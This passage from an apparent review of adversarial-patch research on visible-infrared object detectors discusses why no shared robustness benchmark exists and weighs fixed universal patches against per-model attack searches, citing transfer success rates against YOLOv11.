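The six papers draw on many of the same datasets, but none of them reports results on a shared robustness benchmark for visible-infrared models, with or without patches. Huang and colleagues come closest to a common protocol by reusing three of the four datasets, all four detectors and the 30 per cent size limit that Long and colleagues used. Other fields have shared tests for related problems, such as one cited by Wei and colleagues that measures how well three-dimensional object detectors cope with common corruptions. Those corruptions are not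 designed to defeat a model, so a good score on that test would not show that a model resists a patch optimised to do so.

The easiest shared test to build would be a fixed set of universal patches, released with the images and model weights. Every team could then run the same attack with almost no effort. But fixed patches can make models they were not made for look more robust than they are. MEC-Patches optimised on other detectors succeeded against YOLOv11 only 36.3 to 40.6 per cent of the time, while one optimised on YOLOv11 succeeded 73.6 per cent of the time. A fixed set made on other detectors would therefore have missed nearly half of YOLOv11's weakness. A developer could also train a model on the released patches until the test missed almost all of the model's weakness.

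A benchmark that runs a fresh search on every model avoids this, but its scores depend on population sizes, starting patches and stopping rules, so it would need released code. A benchmark could also combine the two methods, using fixed patches for a quick comparison and a fresh search for the main result.
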